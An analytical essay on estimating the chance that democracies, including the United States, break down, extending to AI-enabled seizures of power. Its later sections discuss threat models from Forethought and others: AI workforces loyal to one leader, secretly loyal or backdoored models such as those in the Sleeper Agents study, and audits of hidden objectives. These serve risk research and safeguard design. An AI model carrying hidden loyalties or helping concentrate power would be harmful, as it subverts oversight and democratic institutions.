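These calculations treat each year as independent, an assumption Skeptonomics gives several reasons to doubt. An American president probably affects the risk of breakdown, and presidents usually change no more than once every four years. The 2008 recession hit many countries at once, and the Arab Spring altered the risk across a whole region.

The blog's most cautious calculation therefore uses a sample of 25, one for each old democracy. The rule of succession then gives 1/27, or 3.7 percent, but the post doesn't say over what period. The 1,076 years average about 43 per country. If each country's history counts as one observation, 3.7 percent is the chance of a breakdown in 43 years, or about 0.09 percent a year, almost the same as the earlier estimate.

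Skeptonomics considers both the 3.7 percent and the annual figure of 0.1 percent, and settles on a range between them, from 0.2 to 1 percent. An annual risk of 1 percent is hard to believe, because a country facing it would have a 65 percent chance of lasting 43 years, and the chance of 25 independent countries all lasting that long is about 0.002 percent. Grouping a country's years together doesn't raise its average risk, because the country still survived all of them.

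Dependence also matters because the risk may be concentrated in a few bad spells. Suppose presidents and prime ministers serve four-year terms, so that the 1,076 years contain 269 terms. The estimate is then 1/271, or 0.37 percent per term. If one leader in twenty is willing to break the rules, and only such leaders endanger democracy, the risk during one of their terms is about 7 percent. The average over all leaders would understate the risk once such a leader had taken office. Skeptonomics similarly notes that plausible assumptions could give a risk of 5 or 10 percent or more for 2020.

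The other reason is that countries' histories are not independent. In the Polity data, Treisman finds that a democracy's hazard falls by about 9 percent for each extra point in its neighbours' average democracy score, although this result does not hold under every coding. Most of the old democracies were also rich countries that lived through the same decades, often as allies. If their 25 histories carry only as much information as five independent ones, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/7 per 43 years. That is about 10 percent over thirty years, and the upper limit rises to about 40 percent. Nobody knows the right number of independent histories, so the upper limit depends on a guess.

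### How a fitted curve gives one in a billion

Przeworski, whose work with Limongi established the income threshold, has published far lower figures. In September 2020 he put the chance that either side would refuse to respect an American election result at 1 in 1.8 million elections, or about one refusal in seven million years with an election every four years. Two months later, his *"American Exceptionalism" and the 2020 Election* (2020) gave 1 in 1.6 million, and his 2021 article gives odds of around 1 in a billion.

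The calculation uses peaceful alternations, meaning elections after which one party hands power to another. Przeworski divided the years from 1820 to 2008 into spells during which a country's elections followed the rules without interruption. He then counted how many spells broke down after a given number of alternations.

| Past alternations | Spells that got this far | Broke down at this point |
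|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 214 |
| 1 | 156 | 26 |
| 2 | 102 | 13 |
| 3 | 72 | 5 |
| 4 | 42 | 4 |
| 5 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 23 | 1 |
| More than 6 | 18 | 0 |

The pattern is clear, and the United States, with 22 alternations by 2020, belongs in the last row. But that row contains only 18 spells. The rule of succession gives a probability of 1/20, or 5 percent, per spell, with an upper limit of about 19 percent. This direct evidence is far too weak to establish a probability as low as 1 in a million.

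The tiny number comes from fitting a curve to all the rows and reading it far from where the breakdowns are. Przeworski used a probit model, which has the form

P(breakdown) = Φ(z), with z = b₀ + b₁ × alternations + b₂ × income + …

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of z. It shrinks very fast as z falls, from 2.3 percent at z = −2 to 1 in 740 at −3 and 1 in a billion at −6. Breakdowns in countries with few alternations and low incomes largely determine the b's, and the model assumes that the same bell curve holds for countries that have never had a breakdown.

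A logistic curve, another standard choice, could fit just as well and give a very different answer. With suitable scaling, it stays within about one percentage point of the bell-curve version everywhere, so researchers could hardly tell the two apart using 292 spells. At z = −6, the logistic curve gives about 1 in 27,000.

The b's are also uncertain. Przeworski estimates that each extra alternation lowers the probability of breakdown by about 0.1 percentage points on average, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.3 points to almost zero. If z is −6 with a standard error of 1, averaging over its possible values gives a probability of about 1 in 90,000, because raising z slightly increases the probability far more than lowering it by the same amount reduces it. Gary King and Langche Zeng drew attention to this problem in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). Skeptonomics cites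 them in criticizing Przeworski for reporting the single most likely value and ignoring the uncertainty around it.

Przeworski also considers a different warning, from a later article by the same pair, that history is a less reliable guide to cases far from anything observed before. He replies that the United States in 2020 had an income and a number of alternations close to those already in his data. However, he also calls the country an outlier in its number of alternations, so the most similar cases in the data are presumably its own earlier years.

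A forecaster can reach a figure like his without using a curve. Suppose she gives a 50 percent chance that old democracies are immune, and uses the rule of succession in case they aren't. After 1,076 safe years her estimate is 1/1,078 × 1/1,078, or about 1 in 1.2 million a year. If she replaces the rule of succession with a steady hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the same safe years give about 1 in 3,900. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 300, and she can't choose between the assumptions from the data. It would take about 3,700 safe years to rule out a hazard of 0.1 percent, and more than six million to rule out 1 in 1.8 million.

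### Democracies now end differently

The calculations so far have treated the hazard as constant. Treisman finds that soldiers used to end democracies about as often as elected leaders did, but now do it much less often. He also uses survival models to estimate how the hazard changed after 1989, holding income, growth and several other traits constant. The table shows the factor by which each kind of breakdown became more or less likely.

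| Coding | Coups after 1989 | Takeovers by incumbents after 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | × 0.28 | × 1.63 |
| Freedom House | × 0.41 | × 1.94 |
| Lexical Index | × 0.49 | × 2.80 |

On all three codings, coups became less likely and takeovers by incumbents more likely. All six estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change, so Treisman's reading, that coups fell and incumbent takeovers stayed at their usual rate, remains possible. But a forecaster who adds the two kinds together may see a steady total while one kind replaces the other. That matters for the United States, where people worry more about a takeover by someone already in office than about a coup by soldiers.

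In the podcast interview *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (Democracy Paradox, 2025), Przeworski says there have been only two coups against democracies since 1997, both in Thailand. The count depends on which countries he regards as democracies, since soldiers also removed elected presidents in Honduras in 2009 and in Mali in 2012. He says coups are rare because leaders have learned to stay in power without tanks in the streets, by controlling the courts, repressing a little and having friends buy the media. He once wrote that nothing was new about Vladimir Putin's way of ruling, but now says he was wrong.

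This change also affects what researchers count. Przeworski points out that they could once date the end of a democracy exactly, such as 23 March 1933 in Germany or 11 September 1973 in Chile. When a leader weakens the opposition over ten years, the date depends on where researchers set the threshold. Lessons from the older, sudden cases may not carry over to gradual ones.

Breakdowns have also come in waves. Many democracies fell between the world wars and again in the 1960s and 1970s, each time after democracy had spread. Treisman notes that both reversals were much larger than any since the latest expansion, which brought in many poorer countries as the Cold War ended. The median income of the countries Polity classes as democracies fell from about $20,000 in 1981 to under $10,000 in 1994. Treisman also cites research by Boix that describes stronger global support for democracy after the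 Cold War.

The 1,076 safe years all come after 1945, so they contain no decade like the 1930s. If such a decade raises the hazard from 0.04 percent to 2 percent a year, thirty years that include one carry a risk of about 19 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for thirty ordinary years. A forecaster who has seen only ordinary years can estimate the risk in those years but has to guess how often decades like the 1930s will occur.

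She could try to avoid the problem by using only recent data, but the more recent the data, the fewer cases she would have. From 1990 to 2008, when the dataset ends, the 25 old democracies could have contributed at most 475 country-years. Even if all of them were safe and independent, the upper limit on the risk would be 0.77 percent a year, or about 21 percent over thirty years.

### Przeworski's doubts

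Przeworski has done as much as almost anyone to show that the past is a good guide to the survival of democracy, so his changes of mind deserve attention. According to *Adam Przeworski* (2020), a review from Democracy Paradox, his 2019 book *Crises of Democracy* still called an outright collapse of democracy at American incomes "out of the realm of the imaginable". But the book's chapter *What May Be Unprecedented?* (Przeworski 2019) compares present conditions with past experience to find out what might be new.

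According to a review in The Nation, two long-term trends concerned Przeworski. Party systems were becoming less stable, and large majorities in Western countries expected their children to be worse off than they were. *How Democracies End*, a review by Heideman (2020), adds that he thought gradual backsliding more realistic for the United States than collapse. Przeworski sketched how it could happen through harsher speech laws, gerrymandering and government by executive order.

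Przeworski wrote that Donald Trump's refusal to accept defeat in 2020 had "shattered" all expectations, in the same article that put the odds at 1 in 1.6 million. He predicted that Trump would leave office peacefully, and about seven weeks later a crowd invaded Congress. In a 2021 article he called the election an anomaly, because he knew of no such event in a rich democracy with a long history of peaceful alternation. He thought that either it was a unique event that researchers could ignore, or past results had depended on a condition that his model left out.

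Przeworski suggested that the missing condition was polarization. In a model he built with Gonzalo Rivero and Tianyang Xi, the losers of an election accept the result only while the difference between winning and losing is smaller than what they would lose by fighting. Polarization widens that difference. It may have mattered little in the past and become decisive only once a country was rich enough for cultural conflicts to outweigh economic ones. Przeworski offers this as an illustration, without claiming it is true. If something like it were true, though, the wealth that appears protective in his statistics would be part of the danger.

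When something happens that was nearly impossible under a model, we should become less confident in the model. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure of a model that puts the chance of an event at 1 in a billion, and 1 percent sure of a rival model that puts it at 1 in 100. If the event happens, the rival becomes about 100,000 times as likely as the original. But American democracy didn't break down in 2020, and Przeworski's model doesn't predict whether losers will concede, so the refusal to concede that year counts against the model less than this example suggests.

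Przeworski (2025) began a public diary in February 2025 by applying his statistical model to the United States, which by then had 23 alternations in office. The model put the probability of democracy's death at "1 in 1.8 million country-years, zero." He then wrote that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening. In his theory, elections keep the peace when winners are moderate and losers can expect another chance. He could not find a precedent for an elected government attempting so large a transformation of the state. Margaret Thatcher's Britain and Javier Milei's Argentina were the nearest he could think of, and neither fitted well.

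The figure from the model hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, apart from the unit it was given in, although the model's inventor completely changed his view of the country. The figure couldn't have changed much, because the model includes income and past alternations in power but not what the president is doing.

Przeworski has since become more specific about where he thinks the danger lies. In April 2025, in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (Przeworski 2025), he expected Trump's project to fail because it offered destruction without a vision of the future. In *Professor Przeworski*, a 2026 interview with Gultasli, he denied there was a worldwide crisis of democracy but said American democracy was "truly in danger." He also dismissed V-Dem's measurements, so his worry about the United States doesn't rest on its experts' scores. He still defended the link between income and democratic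 survival, and pointed out that governments that had weakened democracy in Poland and Hungary later lost elections.

These positions are consistent if the statistics describe what usually happens to rich democracies and the United States has become an exception. But if he can recognize an exception only by looking at it, he cannot use the statistics to predict which country will be next. In the 2025 podcast he described a new project with José Cheibub and Fernando Limongi on whether governments now stay in power by the same means as in the past. He gave no result and said he didn't know.

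### Starting the count again

If the process hasn't changed, the old democracies' years without a breakdown do limit the risk. Assuming independence, an annual risk above 0.34 percent is hard to reconcile with the evidence. A risk of several percent can be ruled out unless the old democracies' fates are very closely linked. This is enough to reject the claim that old democracies fall as easily as young ones, but not to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

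If the process that leads to breakdowns has changed, the count of safe years has to start again. Suppose a new way of seizing power became available in all 25 old democracies. After one year without a breakdown, the upper limit on the new hazard would be about 14 percent a year. After ten years it would be 1.5 percent, and it would take 43 years to return to 0.34 percent. The dangerous period that Davidson expects while AI is becoming powerful could be over long before there were enough new safe years to rule out a high risk. Until then, a forecaster can use the old safe years only if she has other reasons to believe that whatever kept those democracies safe still works.

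## How the choice of reference class changes the estimate

A forecaster who can turn safe years into a probability still has to decide which countries' years to count. The United States is a rich country, a presidential system and one of the oldest democracies. If Nord and colleagues are right, it is also a country where Congress's checks on the president weakened sharply in 2025. These groups of countries have lost their democracies at different rates, and the data don't determine which rate applies to the United States. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1866 and Hans Reichenbach later named.

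### One case in several classes

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a puzzle about a rodeo where 99 percent of the crowd hadn't paid to get in. Among the Canadians there, a third hadn't paid, and among the former Boy Scouts, only 10 percent hadn't. Alfred is the only person there who is both Canadian and a former Boy Scout, so there is no frequency for people who share both traits with him. One could defend 99, 33 or 10 percent as the probability that he sneaked in.

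In general, the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, A and B, neither class contains the other, and

P(outcome | A) ≠ P(outcome | B).

The United States is in this position. Most old democracies don't have a leader who is weakening the checks on his power, and many of the countries that do are young democracies.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects more than the definition of probability as a frequency. He holds that rival definitions have their own versions of it, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) describes the real difficulty as deciding which objective considerations should constrain such beliefs. A forecaster who calls her estimate an opinion still has to decide which past frequencies should influence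 it.

### Classes with a frequency

The broadest reference class is every country. Forethought reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The world had roughly 140 independent countries on average in those years, which makes about 8,500 country-years and a rate of about 2.3 percent per country per year. At that rate, a country has about a 50 percent chance of at least one successful coup over thirty years.

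That figure is implausibly high for Canada. Przeworski's count is two coups against democracies since 1997, or four with Honduras and Mali. With around 90 democracies a year up to 2025, the rate is 0.08 to 0.16 percent per democracy per year, or 2 to 5 percent over thirty years. Counting only coups against democracies in recent decades therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of ten to twenty.

Counting every kind of breakdown raises the estimate again. With about 95 democracies a year, Treisman's totals for 2000 to 2018 work out to an annual rate of 1.2 percent per democracy on Polity's coding and 2.2 percent on V-Dem's. For democracies more than fifty years old, the rate is about 0.09 percent, based on the 1,076 safe years that Skeptonomics counted.

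Leaders who have already begun to weaken the checks on their power are harder to count, because the class has to include those who began and then stopped or lost office. Weyland's forty populist governments can serve as a substitute. Seven of them, or 17.5 percent, led to authoritarian rule. Applying the thirty-year formula to governments instead of years gives a risk of about 18 percent for a country that has one such government in that time and 32 percent for a country that has two. The rate could be too low, because some of the forty governments probably left the checks alone, or too high, because many governed countries with weaker institutions than the American ones.

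Scholars have also estimated the risk for the United States directly. Protect Democracy's *Authoritarian Threat Index* draws on a survey that has polled academics since 2017 and now questions a random sample from a pool of about 1,000 each weekday. One reading put the likelihood of an American breakdown within four years at 19.2 percent. That is about 5 percent a year, or 130 times Treisman's hazard on Polity's threshold. Some of the gap may come from what the respondents count as a breakdown. Much of it probably arises because they are unlikely to be comparing the United States with the average rich country. The figure is a judgement, not an observed frequency. Extending it to thirty years would give 80 percent, but the respondents were not asked about that period.

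### Conquests by small forces

Some people look outside the history of coups for a comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three commanders who overcame much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and by 1521 had conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand men, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannon.

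Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese won through a modest lead in technology and better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico. His main concern is an AI that takes power for itself, but he also imagines a faction with AI advisers defeating people without them. This second scenario is closer to an AI-enabled seizure of power, although the advisers end up in charge.

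The conquests fit Forethought's argument less well than they first appear to. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. He won by persuading those allies to fight for him, whereas Forethought worries that a plotter won't need to persuade anyone.

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he picked his cases to fit. He answers that three such conquerors from one small region in one short period can't be a coincidence, and that they weren't preceded by a long list of failures. He also predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a similar story must exist, went looking, and only then learned of Afonso. This is a fair test of whether there were more successes to find, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and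 only four are known to have survived.

The estimated success rate depends on how many failures are counted. With three successes and no failures, the rule of succession gives a conqueror an 80 percent chance of success. Ten failures would lower that to about 27 percent, and a hundred would lower it to about 4 percent. Even a complete count would give only the chance of success per expedition, so a forecaster would still need to know how often expeditions set out.

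One commenter argued that disease explains most of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and most of the other leaders before Pizarro arrived, and by some estimates Old World diseases eventually killed more than 90 percent of the native population of the Americas. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But the reference class should include the African societies that held out for centuries, whichever side is right about disease.

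### A more capable species

Another comparison is with the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that spread across the world, took over much of the land and left many other species extinct or dependent on human goodwill.

It is hard to get a rate from animal extinctions. North America lost most of its large mammals around the time people arrived, while Africa kept most of its, and researchers still dispute how much of the loss climate caused. Counting only large American mammals gives a very high rate, and counting all animals gives a much lower one. Either way, the thousands of species are far from independent cases, because what happened to them is arguably the result of a single event.

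The comparison between species is also more relevant to the risk that AI systems escape human control altogether than to the risk that a president or chief executive uses them to seize power. In the second case, the winners and losers are all people, and the losers may have some of the same AI systems.

### The estimates side by side

The table applies 1 − (1 − h)^30 wherever there is a usable annual rate h.

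| Reference class | Source and sample | Annual rate | Over 30 years | In common with an AI-enabled seizure | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups in all countries | Forethought: over 200 successes, 1950–2010 | About 2.3% | About 50% | A few insiders take a state illegally | Rich, old democracies, which had hardly any |
| Coups against democracies | Przeworski: 2 since 1997, or 4 | 0.08–0.16% | 2–5% | The target is a democracy | Takeovers by leaders already in office |
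| Breakdown of any democracy | Treisman: 22 or 40, 2000–2018 | 1.2–2.2% | 31–49% | Includes takeovers by elected leaders | A sudden seizure, in many cases |
| Breakdown of old, mostly rich democracies | Skeptonomics: none in 1,076 country-years | 0.09% | 3% (upper limit 10%) | The same kind of country | Any breakdown to learn from |
| Democracies whose leader is weakening checks | Weyland's populists as a stand-in: 7 of 40 governments | No honest annual rate; 17.5% per government | 18% with one such government, 32% with two | The leader already commands the state | Strong institutions, in many cases |
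| Conquests by small forces | AI Impacts: 3 successes, failures not counted | No honest rate | None | Better technology and strategy beat numbers | Insiders taking over their own state |
| Arrival of a more capable species | One arrival, by humans | No honest rate | None | A large gap in ability | A state, a plot and human winners |

The thirty-year estimate ranges from about 2 percent to about 50 percent across the rows that have a rate, although every calculation uses the same formula. No row in the table includes a plotter whose machines could do the work of soldiers and officials.

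### One study, four answers

Each of Treisman's statistical models weighs several traits at once. Roth and Tolbert point out that training a model doesn't remove the problem of choosing a reference class, because it amounts to forming reference classes automatically. Treisman's results also depend on the definition of failure.

| Coding | What counts as failure | Annual hazard | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
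| Freedom House | The country is no longer "free" | 0.006 | 17% |
| V-Dem | It is no longer an electoral democracy | 0.0007 | 2% |
| Polity | Its score falls below 6 | 0.0004 | 1% |
| Lexical Index | It falls below level 4, so elections are no longer competitive | 0.0000002 | 0.0006% |

For the same country, the same author's estimate of the risk is about fourteen times as high with Freedom House's threshold as with Polity's. Treisman finds that about a third of the country-years Freedom House rates "partly free" still count as democracies on Polity's scale.

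This disagreement is easier to handle than the one between classes, because anyone who took personal control of the United States would push the country across all four thresholds. A seizure therefore can't be more likely than the least likely of these events, which makes Freedom House's 17 percent a very loose upper bound. The Lexical Index figure is the lowest, but it comes from a model with an implausibly extreme coefficient, so Polity's 1 percent is the lowest credible bound. That bound applies only to the kinds of seizure in the data.

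### Choosing a class to fit the conclusion

With this many reference classes available, a writer can start with a conclusion and then find a class that supports it, even if every number is correct. American history alone could support either a high or a low estimate. In Treisman's Polity model, the annual hazard of democratic breakdown in the United States reached 1 in 25 at several points in the nineteenth century, around the Civil War and in the Gilded Age. At that rate, the risk over thirty years would be 71 percent.

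Resemblance is a poor guide to choosing a reference class, because some past event will always resemble the scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs each of six dangers from AI with a historical event. It pairs a sudden loss of control to an AI with the Chilean coup of 1973, in which a covert, coordinated group quickly overthrew a government after 46 years of democracy. It pairs a gradual loss of control with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares, which recovered within half an hour.

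These cases are reasonable as illustrations, and Chin assigns no probabilities, but a reader who treats one of them as a reference class can be misled. Treisman's hazard for Chile in 1972 was 0.11, which would compound to 97 percent over thirty years if it held every year. Spain's attempted coup of February 1981, which soldiers also planned in secret, resembles the scenario about as well as Chile does, but it collapsed within a day and so suggests a low estimate.

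Forecasters can't easily guard against this by choosing a reference class before they look up its rate, because most already know roughly what the rates are. They can at least apply their objections evenly. Someone who dismisses the conquistadors as a precedent because Spain in 1519 had nothing like AI should recognize that the same objection applies to Sweden in 1970.

### The narrowest class with enough data

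Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a country known to be an old democracy, that means using the rate for old democracies, if it is reliable, instead of the rate for all democracies or all countries.

A narrower reference class resembles an AI-enabled seizure of power more closely but contains fewer observations. The standard error of a rate h estimated from n independent country-years is √(h(1 − h)/n). For a rate of 2 percent, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 2,000 country-years and about 2 points with 50, which is as large as the estimate.

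Statisticians can use Akaike's information criterion to decide whether to divide a reference class. It equals 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of rates estimated and L is the probability those rates give to what happened, and a lower score is better. Suppose that 60 breakdowns occurred in 3,000 country-years, all of them among the 2,000 that belong to young democracies. A single rate of 2 percent scores about 590. Separate rates of 3 percent for young democracies and zero for old ones score about 543, so separating them is better by this criterion. But the method needs data from both sides of the division. Forecasters can't use it to decide whether to separate countries where machines can replace soldiers, because no such country is in the data.

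The rule works well at first on the table. Narrowing the class from all countries to all democracies to old democracies lowers the thirty-year figure from about 50 percent to 3 percent. But the rule doesn't settle whether to use old democracies or democracies with a leader who is weakening checks, because the two classes overlap and neither is narrower. The countries in both form a narrower class, but there may be only a handful of them. Suppose there have been five. If none fell, the rule of succession puts the risk for the next one at 1 in 7, or 14 percent. If one fell, as Venezuela did on the Lexical Index, the risk is 2 in 7, or 29 percent.

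Disagreements between models are easier to resolve with many predictions. Roth and Tolbert show that two equally well-supported models can't keep disagreeing about many people at once. Suppose one hospital model gives each of a thousand patients a 30 percent chance of readmission, and another gives the same patients 10 percent. If 290 return, the hospital knows to correct the second model. Researchers could test two models that disagree about old, rich democracies in the same way, but there are only a few dozen such countries, and getting an answer might take centuries. Roth and Tolbert think statistics alone doesn't solve the problem for a single case.

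### Averaging over classes

A forecaster who can't choose might give each class a weight and add up:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

where the p's are the estimates and the weights sum to 1. This has the merit of showing her uncertainty openly. Take the 50 percent for coups in all countries, the 3 percent for old democracies and the 18 percent for one populist government. Equal weights give about 24 percent. With 90 percent of the weight on old democracies and 5 percent on each of the others, the result is about 6 percent.

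Of that 6 percent, the class of all countries contributes 2.5 points and the class of old democracies 2.7, although old democracies have eighteen times the weight. High estimates have a large effect on an average of this kind, so even a small weight on an unsuitable class needs to be justified. Adding another version of a class with a high estimate can also raise the total, so the choice of which classes to include matters too.

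The method of averaging also changes the estimate. The ordinary average of Treisman's four thirty-year figures is about 5 percent, while their geometric average (the fourth root of their product) is about 0.4 percent. Neither average makes much sense here, because the four figures are probabilities of different events.

### Shared causes

Another approach is to compare cases in which the same causes are at work. *The propensity theory* (2007) takes a similar approach and claims to solve the reference class problem. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality to restate the idea that a probability can belong to a single case.

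Roth and Tolbert give an example of why it helps to think about causes. At the Cosmos Club in Washington, a woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a member, and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was black, as were most attendants but few members. However, every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin did not. Someone who thought about how the club worked would have judged by clothes rather than race.

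This rule removes the species row from the table, because its only similarity to a coup is a gap in ability. It also splits the problem by who is trying to seize power. A president who chooses the AI systems his government uses already has lawful command, as Weyland's populists did, so their row is the closest match. A group of officers is closer to the row for coups against democracies. A company executive has better technology but no office, and so resembles a conquistador more than a general, but the conquistador row has no rate. Averaging the three would hide that the historical record covers one of them reasonably well and another hardly at all.

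The rule is only as good as the forecaster's knowledge of the causes. Roth and Tolbert accept that a theory of how the world works can justify a choice of class, but add that such theories also need testing against data and that several may predict equally well. In the populist row, for example, suppose that thirty of the thirty-three governments under which democracy survived lacked at least one of Weyland's two conditions, weak institutions and a chance to win overwhelming support. A forecaster who accepts his theory, and agrees that the United States lacks both, would compare it only with those thirty. The rule of succession then gives 1 in 32, or about 3 percent per government. A forecaster who thinks Weyland chose the conditions to fit the outcomes would keep the 17.5 percent from the same forty governments.

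## Which features of AI scenarios break the comparison

Forethought names three "risk factors" through which advanced AI could change how people seize power. They are AI workforces loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Its report also describes much faster plots, plotters who run companies, and rulers who need no supporters once they have won. These features affect different parts of a forecast: who can try to seize power, how often they try and succeed, whether others notice in time, and how long the new rule lasts.

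Besides much more capable AI, the two kinds of loyalty would require governments and armed forces to put it to work.

### Machines that obey one person

Replacing soldiers and officials with machines that always obey would mainly raise the success rate of attempts to seize power. In a made-up example, a plan needs ten people in key posts to obey, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so. All ten obey about 11 percent of the time. If machines fill five of the posts, the figure rises to 33 percent, and if they fill nine, to 80 percent. Automating only part of a state could therefore make a plot much more likely to succeed, though a few remaining people could still stop it.

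Real soldiers don't decide independently, because they watch one another. Copies of one AI system would be even less independent, since they would probably all respond to the same order in the same way. If that system has a 50 percent chance of obeying an unlawful order, the plan works about half the time, however many posts it involves. If its designers have reduced the chance to 1 percent, the plan almost never works, and the machines are a better safeguard for democracy than the ten people were. Automation replaces many separate decisions with one, and the people who write the system's instructions largely make that decision in advance.

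This feature matters only if machines can do a soldier's or an official's whole job, the state uses them widely, and their instructions put one person above the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson suggests that current law might even allow American military robots to follow the president's instructions alone.

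No army has robots that can do everything a soldier does. Armies use AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets, and some drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last stretch of an attack. Forethought notes that designers build military AI only to follow instructions and rely on human operators to keep it within the law. An army that removed the operators without training the AI to refuse some orders would lose that safeguard, even if nobody involved was planning a coup.

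AI may change government offices sooner than armies. Governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch many more people and enforce the law selectively against his opponents. He would need no robots and perhaps no illegal orders. This would be ordinary executive aggrandizement, with more capacity to carry it out.

Forethought suggests several safeguards. Different officers could command different groups of machines, or large groups could need approval from several people, and perhaps a court, before acting. Governments could bar autonomous weapons from firing on people at home and leave domestic unrest to human troops. Engineers could also add an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. A determined president might remove some of these protections, but doing so would warn everyone else.

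### Hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the army or ministry that bought it while working for someone else. This would mainly lower the chance of detection. An ordinary plotter has to recruit people, and any of them may report him. If each of ten recruits has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one reports the plot is about 40 percent. A plotter who could have the loyalty built into software might need few recruits or none. Hidden loyalties would also let more people attempt a seizure of power, because a plotter would need no rank or office.

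There is some evidence that AI systems can hide such behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in their input, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But responding to a trigger is much simpler than acting on a loyalty, which would have to guide a system in situations its training had not covered. Forethought judged in April 2025 that AI systems could then learn only basic deception that was easy to discover, and that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent system would be very difficult.

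The evidence on whether testers can detect hidden aims or backdoors in AI systems is mixed. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data. This supports Forethought's advice to give auditors full access. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that testers can't find by querying it. The proof is about programs that sort inputs into categories, so it shows what is possible in principle but is only weak evidence about a military AI system.

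Forethought is most worried about a company that has automated its own research. An executive could order obedient AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached a military system. Companies have automated part of this work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes a March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. The prediction was slightly early: Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. But writing code is only part of developing a model, and people still set the direction of the research.

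The most obvious safeguard is to buy AI from several suppliers and have their systems check one another. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to four companies. Such contracts would not help if one company's AI ended up designing or checking everyone else's products, which Forethought considers possible if that company gets far ahead.

### Better AI than anyone else has

Exclusive access to superior AI could raise the success rate of takeovers even if the army has no robots. Takeovers by elected leaders are usually long contests with courts, legislators and rival parties, and a leader with much better advice could gain an edge at every stage. The AI could also help him judge when to act, so there might be fewer hopeless attempts and a larger share might succeed.

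One AI project would need a large and lasting lead, and a few people within it would need to keep its best systems to themselves. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. It also thinks a chief executive could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity, and a head of state could do so by citing national security.

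A mild version of this gap between internal and public systems exists already, because companies use new systems internally for months before releasing them. If AI sped up research tenfold, a six-month delay would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace. Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organization Apollo Research, expect companies to use some systems only internally and never release them. They warn that a company could accumulate power this way without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders know very little about these internal uses, so they can't easily tell how large the gap is.

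Stix and colleagues read more than twenty passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to include a company's internal use. That could give regulators a legal basis for overseeing internal use, but only if courts accepted the reading.

A lead in AI is much less certain to turn into power over a country. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the claim that the first state to build superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage. They point out that this requires a sudden leap in ability, because rivals can keep up with gradual improvement. They assume the leap in order to criticize people who want states to race to build it. The same condition applies inside a country. If the best AI improves steadily and several companies stay close together, opponents can buy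 a system that is nearly as good.

### Less time to react

Speed would reduce the chance that anyone notices a plot in time. If outsiders had a 10 percent chance of discovering a plot each month, one that took two years to prepare would stay secret about 8 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for one that took three months. Historically, raising a private army took many people and a long time, so governments had many chances to stop it. Forethought thinks AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and could then build the weapons in automated factories.

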